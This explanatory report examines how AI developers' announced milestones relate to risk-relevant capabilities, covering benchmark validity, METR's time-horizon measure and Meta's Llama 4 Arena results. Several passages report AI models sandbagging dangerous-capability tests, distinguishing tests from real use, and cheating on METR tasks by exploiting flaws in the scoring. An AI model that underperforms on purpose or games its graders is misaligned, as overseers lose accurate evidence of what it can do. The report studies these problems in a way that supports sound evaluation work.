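# Announced AI milestones and the capabilities that matter for risk

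## What makes a capability relevant to risk, and what an announcement reports

An announced milestone is an achievement that a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) publicises, usually a record score on a test, a solved problem or a project goal reached. Governments, safety researchers and the developers' own risk teams look instead for risk-relevant capabilities, which are abilities that a system would need to cause severe harm or help someone cause it. For example, they want to know whether a system could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether it could carry out AI research with little human help.

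In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Each system could play only one game, and it was unclear what either victory implied about the general ability of machines. In the 2020s, a single model can write code, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, so a record in one field can be evidence of its ability in another, including a dangerous one. The strength of that evidence depends on how the record was achieved.

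### From a harm to a public statement

A published number about a risk depends on an account of how the harm could happen, the capability the harm would require, tasks used as a proxy for that capability, and a score on those tasks. The public statement about the score comes last.

One harm that hacking can cause is a criminal gang locking a hospital out of its computers for ransom. Analysts start by working out how the attack would go, which is called threat modelling. The gang would get in, spread through the network, encrypt the files and demand money. The analysts then identify the abilities that the attack requires, such as finding unrepaired flaws in software. Nobody can test these on a working hospital, so testers choose tasks that stand in for the attack, such as finding flaws in programs that the testers already know about. The model attempts the tasks, a grader scores the attempts,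 and someone at the company writes a sentence about the score.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites a real number of this kind. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The implications for the hospital depend on every step. The attack plan may be wrong, since a gang with a stolen password doesn't need new flaws. Finding a flaw also doesn't show that the agent can exploit it, let alone stay unnoticed for a week afterwards. The tasks may lack what makes real attacks hard, such as defenders who watch the network. The score could be too high because the model saw the answers in training, or too low because the testers gave it too little time. And newspapers may report a competition result about finding flaws as a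 claim that AI hacks like an expert.

Such errors can understate danger as easily as they overstate it. A model that is poor at finding flaws but writes convincing fraudulent emails in forty languages would do badly on this test and still be very useful to the gang.

For *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), McGregor, Lu and colleagues read the documentation of 26 popular tests for language models and listed 57 ways in which a test could give its users faulty information for a decision. One is that developers can run the test as often as they like. The researchers rated all 26 tests as carrying significant risk on at least one of five dimensions, which include correctness, coverage and how well the test holds up over time. These ratings rest on expert judgement, and when five of the researchers separately rated the same test, they agreed only moderately. The list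 of failures therefore deserves more weight than any single rating.

### What a score depends on

Most announced scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. For example, MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes one case. Two researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later.

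A test is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. By late 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU. Further progress hardly shows up on a saturated test, so a safety team that was once reassured by low scores on it needs a harder one.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and computing time. The Code of Practice is a 2025 document on how developers of the most capable models can comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its glossary, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, describes elicitation as technical work that lets testers measure the full range of what a model can likely do. Elicitation can be expensive. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for one high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

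Much of the work of elicitation is building the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. A model that fails a programming task when it can only reply in text may complete it once a scaffold lets it run the code, read the error message and try again. Two scores for the same model are therefore hard to compare if the scaffolds differ.

A human baseline is the result that people achieve on the same tasks. The comparison depends heavily on who the people are and how long the tasks take. Bengio and colleagues note that on one benchmark of AI research engineering, agents did better than humans at two-hour tasks but worse at eight-hour ones. The evaluation organisation METR also bases its time horizon measure on how long people take to complete tasks.

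Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it, or with one model than with another. For misuse, uplift is a closer measure of risk than a model's solo score, because the danger is in what a person can do with the model that they couldn't do before. Measuring uplift requires human participants, and their own impressions of it are unreliable. In one study of tools from early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19%.

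A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards or other action. A developer may act on a threshold without proof that a model has reached it, whereas an announced milestone requires a success. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Ruling out an ability is hard because a model that fails a test might have succeeded with one more prompt or tool.

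### Whether the test supports the claim

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a test score. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes judging validity by asking exactly what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match.

The guide distinguishes criteria, which testers can measure directly, from constructs, which they cannot. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion. A high score for it is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but poor evidence of intelligence, which is a construct. In the guide's main example, a high score on GPQA supports the claim that a model answers hard multiple-choice questions in science. Companies have used such results to claim "graduate-level reasoning", which would also need evidence from other kinds of work.

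A model can get the right answers on a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance dropped by over 20%. The classifier's original score was accurate for the test images but close to useless as a guide to its performance on undiagnosed patients, who would not yet have a drain. The Code of Practice makes the same distinction between internal validity (accurate results in the test setting) and external validity (results that can stand in for behaviour elsewhere).

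The three questions do not settle whether a claim is true. A model may well have an ability that the cited benchmark does not establish, so rejecting the claim because the benchmark is inadequate would also be a mistake.

### What the well-known benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how thoroughly familiar benchmarks cover the abilities and behavioural tendencies that matter for severe risk. It used the Code of Practice as its standard, which names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The study took 13 abilities and 9 behavioural tendencies from the Code's list of what developers should examine in a model.

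The team picked five benchmarks, including MMLU, from those reported in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted every question into one or more of the Code's categories. As a check, experts had labelled 597 questions by hand, and the model's labels agreed well with theirs (kappa was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

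In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the Code tested the tendency to hallucinate (present falsehoods as fact), and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. The shares overlap because a question could have more than one label. In total, 31 questions covered offensive hacking and 17 covered CBRN weapons. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research and development.

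The 61.6% figure overstates how deliberate the attention to hallucination is. About 88,600 of the questions under that heading are exam questions from MMLU alone. The sorting put them there because it treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

The zero counts are more reliable, though they partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics, so programming skill, which both hacking and AI research require, had little chance to appear. The six benchmarks also exclude SecureBio, a test that their own survey lists in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Most importantly, the study covered only public benchmarks, not the developers' own risk tests or the confidential ones that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run for them. The researchers reply that tests the public cannot see do nothing for public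 accountability. That is a fair complaint about disclosure. The count shows that a high score on a well-known benchmark is almost no evidence about loss of control, but it does not show that nobody was testing for it.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,188 items from 19 public tests aimed at the four risks and ran 18 models on them. Their safety score measures how a model behaves when someone asks for harmful help or puts it under pressure. For ability, they use a separate capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still have the ability to carry it out, which someone who gets around the refusal could then use.

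### The evaluation gap and four distortions

Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a finding that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They give three causes: many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use, and no tester can foresee every use. In one study they cite, extra training to sound warm or empathetic made language models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

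The gap would exist even if every developer published everything at once in careful language. Four distortions can widen the distance between what a model can do and what the public hears:

- Selection of results: a developer publishes the favourable tests, runs or averages and leaves out the rest.
- Delay: the public learns of an ability long after the developer does.
- Inflated wording: a statement claims more than the test measured.
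- Tests that miss ability: a model can do more than its score shows.

Emmerson and colleagues' data give an idea of how much developers could raise a reported score by choosing how to calculate it. They put each question to a model in several versions and scored the model twice, once on the average of its answers and once on its worst answer to each question. The worst-case score was lower for all 18 models, by between 14 and 37 points out of 100. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 88 to 73 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 72 to 36. Both scores correctly summarize the same answers, and developers usually choose between them privately when reporting their own results. Outsiders can seldom rerun the tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which four of 24 language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results.

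Delay arises because companies train a model and use it themselves before releasing it, if they release it at all. The leading developers have internal models more capable than anything the public can use, according to Bengio and colleagues, and outsiders learn little about how staff use them.

Tests usually miss a capability because of weak elicitation, but a model may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A developer could arrange this to avoid regulation, and Eriksson and colleagues report that it is not difficult. In a 2024 study, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. The Code of Practice also covers the case where a model sandbags without instruction after detecting that it is being evaluated. Bengio and colleagues write that by early 2026 models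 more commonly distinguished tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

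## METR's time horizon: a risk measure that became a headline

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning METR predicted that it would succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert about that long.

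Ordinary benchmarks could not provide such a rating. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but nobody can easily say how much harder, so scores on the two can't be combined into one long record. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts very different models on the same scale, from GPT-2 at about two seconds to GPT-5 at about three hours. The scale also matters for safety, because a model that can finish a week of work on a research project or a computer network break-in needs much less human direction than one that can manage only one-minute steps.

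METR's chart of horizons against release dates soon reached a general audience. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the decades-long exponential growth in the power of computer chips. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development and presume that it also convinced investors.

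### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, also describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about programming syntax, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, fixing the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, takes about 30 hours.

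METR times a task by paying skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can with the same instructions as the AI. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average in which one very slow person counts for less. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically collects about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

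METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the model, and runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Some runs pass only because the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before METR changes any score.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails:

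logit(p) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p is the model's predicted chance of success on it, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. METR picks the h and b that best fit the model's results, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

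GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, can serve as an example. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. Success 80% of the time means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The bracket, log₂ 137 − log₂ 25, comes to 2.454. Dividing 1.386 by 2.454 gives a b of about 0.565, and with h and b in hand the formula predicts success at any length:

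- For a 30-minute task the bracket is 2.19 and the log-odds are 1.24, so GPT-5 should succeed about 78% of the time.
- For an 8-hour task the bracket is −1.81 and the log-odds are −1.02, so it should succeed about 26% of the time.

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with each doubling in length cutting its odds of success by a little over 40%. It therefore fails more than a fifth of the tasks that take a person half an hour, which is well within its time horizon, and completes about a quarter of those that take a full working day.

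### How people misread the number

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human two hours, as METR (2026) stressed in a January note on the limits of the measure. Many readers instead take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. Running all night does not prove that a model has a long horizon. In METR's example, an AI that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, since a thousand people could have split the work between them.

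The 50% is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs being all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success, and a user can't tell from a task's length alone which of the three groups it falls into.

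An 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do everything a programmer does in a day, because METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and someone who knows the code would often be quicker. Real work also involves other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and the time horizon at that success rate is far shorter than the one on the chart. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require around 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

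The horizon also depends on the field, so a figure quoted without the words "on software tasks" means little. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. In its note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### The record from March 2025 to June 2026

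METR originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It regarded this trend as more important than any single model's score. By January 2026, the horizon had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

However, METR was running out of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released that month, expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

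The change of task suite moved the scores of models that had not changed. GPT-5's score rose by 55%, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Growth looked faster because older models scored lower and newer ones higher. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR reused the oldest models' earlier scores instead of rerunning them. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better. Still, someone who wanted to show acceleration could have picked the shortest of these doubling times.

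| Model | 50% horizon on the original suite (95% interval) | 50% horizon on the January 2026 suite (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 to 94 min) | 60 min (32 to 106 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 hours, corrected (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

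Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, and METR first estimated its 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and reduced Opus 4.6's to about 12 hours.

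That was still more than double the figure for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalled predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra already felt that this prediction was "much too conservative", even without taking the 12 hours literally.

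The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest in the suite. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Saturation of the task suite widens the error bars, and a headline that omits them can report a jump that may be mostly noise.

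Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can also take a month away from their jobs.

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model better known for its hacking ability, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR's test suite had only five tasks of that length, and METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

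A month later, METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tests. Counting those runs as passes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as fails may understate its ability, since it might have solved the tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there.

The chart also has gaps. METR publishes a horizon only after a model is public, and in May it had not published one for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Anyone who treated the highest point on the chart as the limit of what AI could do would have been out of date, even if the measurement was sound.

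### How far the statistics hold up

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They looked at which models passed each task to estimate how hard it was for AI, much as exam boards use students' answers to estimate how hard a question is. They then compared difficulty with human time, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

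The relationship was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a half-hour task was only slightly harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The new method also predicted results better on tasks the researchers had left out of the fitting.

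Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They found that a score for each model's general ability on the suite, calculated without reference to human time, could be rescaled to match METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart therefore seems to track models' real ability at these tasks. The conversion of that ability into hours is less certain, and the researchers see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line.

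Errors in the human times are another problem. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor points out that METR lists the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

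Noise of this kind tends to inflate the best models' horizons, because those depend on the longest tasks, and the longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

The same note tried other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6:

- METR replaced the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, although its results were now strictly better. Failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, which stretches it out at the long end.
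- Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the horizon by 40% to just over 7 hours. The gap came almost entirely from a few tasks in machine learning research, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- With all human times capped at 8 hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

Most of these choices lower the 50% horizon, but the results stay within the published intervals. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. It is also the part that a developer could exploit. *how to game the metr plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting 1 to 4 hours, the range of the best 2025 models, and that their topics were public. A company that trained its model on similar problems could have raised the model's horizon without meaning to. A commenter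 replied that this is a much bigger problem for a current model's score than for the six-year trend, which has also appeared in other data.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from 29 November 2026, supports the reply. It carried the uncertainty about human times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, while METR's own correction for noise lowered them, so it isn't clear whether the published figures are too high or too low.

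These errors matter less for forecasts than they seem to. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. The same factor matters more to someone deciding what a model can safely do today, because it is the difference between a long afternoon's work and two full days.

The trend would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler describes one way this could happen, but the public data aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks look shorter than they are, and growth has been faster than the chart suggests. In its January note, METR raises a related worry about the long tasks that nobody has timed. If researchers consistently misjudge those lengths in one direction, the acceleration of 2025 could be smaller or larger than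 it appeared.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that it is roughly ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. METR's March note found that most alternative curves made it longer, in some cases doubling it. The two analyses therefore disagree about both the direction and the size of the error. METR has called the 80% figure an afterthought to the original study, and it is a poor basis for deciding which tasks a model can do reliably.

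### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented them as evidence on whether public models could speed up AI research and development, which ties the time horizon to a specific risk. The full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

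The new suite includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had projected that models would complete week-long tasks some time in 2027, assuming the horizon would keep doubling at the older pace of every six or seven months.

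News reports, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gave a doubling time of four months for the original chart. The original study's figure was seven months. Four months is closer to the 131 days that METR calculated in January 2026 for the period since 2023. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is not obviously an acceleration, because it lies between that figure and the 89 days METR calculated in January for the period since 2024. The fast growth of the previous two years had continued into much longer tasks.

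The working-week figure is the weaker of the two. METR acknowledges that most human times in the new suite are estimates, and tasks with estimated times proved the least reliable in the old suite. The new tasks also lie beyond the range in which Nguyen and Fithian could check how human time relates to difficulty. The true figure could plausibly be two days or two weeks.

### Tasks that need judgment

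Every task in the older suites had an answer that a program could check. Developers also train their models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so models may improve most on the kind of work that METR finds easiest to measure. METR acknowledged in its January note that, to avoid overstating real-world performance, its gradable tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones developers train on.

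Research also includes decisions that no program can check at the time, such as which question to pursue next. The November update therefore added a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs and judged none good enough to use. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

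Scores on the design task have improved, though. A year earlier, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar", but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached "borderline above the bar". METR still would not use any of the designs, so a borderline pass evidently does not mean that the evaluation is useful. There are also too few judgment tasks to support a trend line or a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

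The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The results fit with developers' own experience. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found far shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's data on real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

Models' weak judgment makes it harder for AI to take over a research programme entirely, which is one route to danger. It is less of an obstacle when people still choose the questions and models do the checkable work. A laboratory that works this way could speed up its research considerably before any model designs an evaluation that METR would want to use.

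## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena: reporting the best of many attempts

METR runs a model six times on every task and counts all the results. A company that tests many versions of a model can instead publish the best rating and withhold the others. Researchers concluded that Meta had done this on the Chatbot Arena, then the most closely watched ranking of language models, before it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

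### From votes to a rating

The Chatbot Arena is a website, opened in 2023, where anyone can compare models for free. A visitor types a question and gets two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so voters can't favor a famous name. Because visitors keep asking new questions, it is harder for companies to train on the test in advance.

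A plain average of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena corrects for this with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players of sports and games. It finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, given this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a tie counts as half a win for each model, and that a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins 53% of the time.

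### What Meta announced and what it released

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with open weights, so anyone could download and modify it. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised the model's value for money, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score was enough for second place on LMArena, the new name for the Chatbot Arena.

People could not download the experimental version. LMArena soon said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

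The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the model fell from second place to fifth under style control, LMArena's optional adjustment for length and formatting. That is a small drop compared with 30 places, so Meta's customisation probably changed more than the length and formatting of the answers.

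heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule specifically forbade customised models. Meta had also put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, and its announcement was literally true. But readers had to notice two words in a sentence about Maverick to realise that the score belonged to a different model.

The downloadable Maverick was still a respectable model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th on a capabilities index of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time. The difference between 2nd and 15th matters for risk because a developer cannot recall open weights, and users can train the safeguards out of them. Anyone who accepted Meta's figure would have thought that any criminal with enough computing power could now run nearly the best AI in the world.

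### Twenty-seven private attempts

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter unreleased models in the Arena under anonymous labels, see the ratings and then publish only the one they preferred. The paper examined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. From January to March 2025, it counted 27 of these unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and none from academic laboratories. Including the separate leaderboard for images raised Meta's total to 43.

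Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, as the paper discloses. They inferred who had made each anonymous model by asking the model. TechCrunch noted that this method is not foolproof, but Sara Hooker, one of the researchers, said that LMArena had not disputed the preliminary findings.

Publishing the best of many ratings inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose that 27 variants all have a true rating of 1400. Each has received a limited number of votes, so its measured rating differs from 1400 by a random amount. If the standard error is 10 points, about two-thirds of the measured ratings fall between 1390 and 1410. But the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the company can expect its best variant to score about 1420. Even if the company reports that score accurately,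 there is a 99% chance that it is at least 10 points too high.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants tested, from about 6 points for two to 15 for ten and 22 for fifty. It shrinks as the winning variant collects votes after its release, because the new votes don't have this bias. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, and another 1,200 votes after release would reduce an inflation of 20 points to about 10.

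Variants usually differ in quality, and then part of the gain is real. If their true ratings and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 28 points above the average variant. Half of that lead comes from luck and half from the model being better by the voters' standards.

Singh and colleagues simulated the same effect, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Their live experiment is more convincing. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

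If 38 points correspond to about nine places, 20 points of luck cannot explain Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd. Most of that gap must come from the customisation. The 27 attempts would have helped Meta find the customised version that voters liked best.

### Who receives the data

Each contest also gives developers data on what Arena users ask, which helps them prepare their next models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, one model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests. The highest daily share for any model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

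To measure how much the data helped, the team trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they received. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the Arena, the copy without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark, fell slightly. The Arena data had improved the model's performance on the Arena, with no sign that it had added to the model's knowledge.

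The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. That can distort the ratings of the models it still shows, because the mix of questions changes over time and a retired model's old results stay in the calculation. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final ranking.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

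The operators, now called Arena, rejected much of this. They estimated that privately testing 50 variants, with 3,000 votes each, would raise a score by around 11 points, and said this gain would fade to zero as new votes came in. They also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. Their own figure is plausible, because 3,000 votes would reduce the standard error to roughly 5 points, and the calculation above gives a gain of about 11 points for an error of that size. They added that the two identical copies had scored within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company can exploit differences within those margins by publishing the higher of two scores.

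One dispute is mostly about definitions. Arena said the paper put the share for open models at 8.8%, and that the correct figure was 40.9%. The paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights, which together make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena also denied that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. It said that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site could handle. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, so the earlier rules were evidently not entirely clear. Arena also pointed out that an AI model, rather than human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers in the training experiment. ArenaHard rankings normally match the Arena's very closely, but the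 match could be looser for models trained on Arena data.

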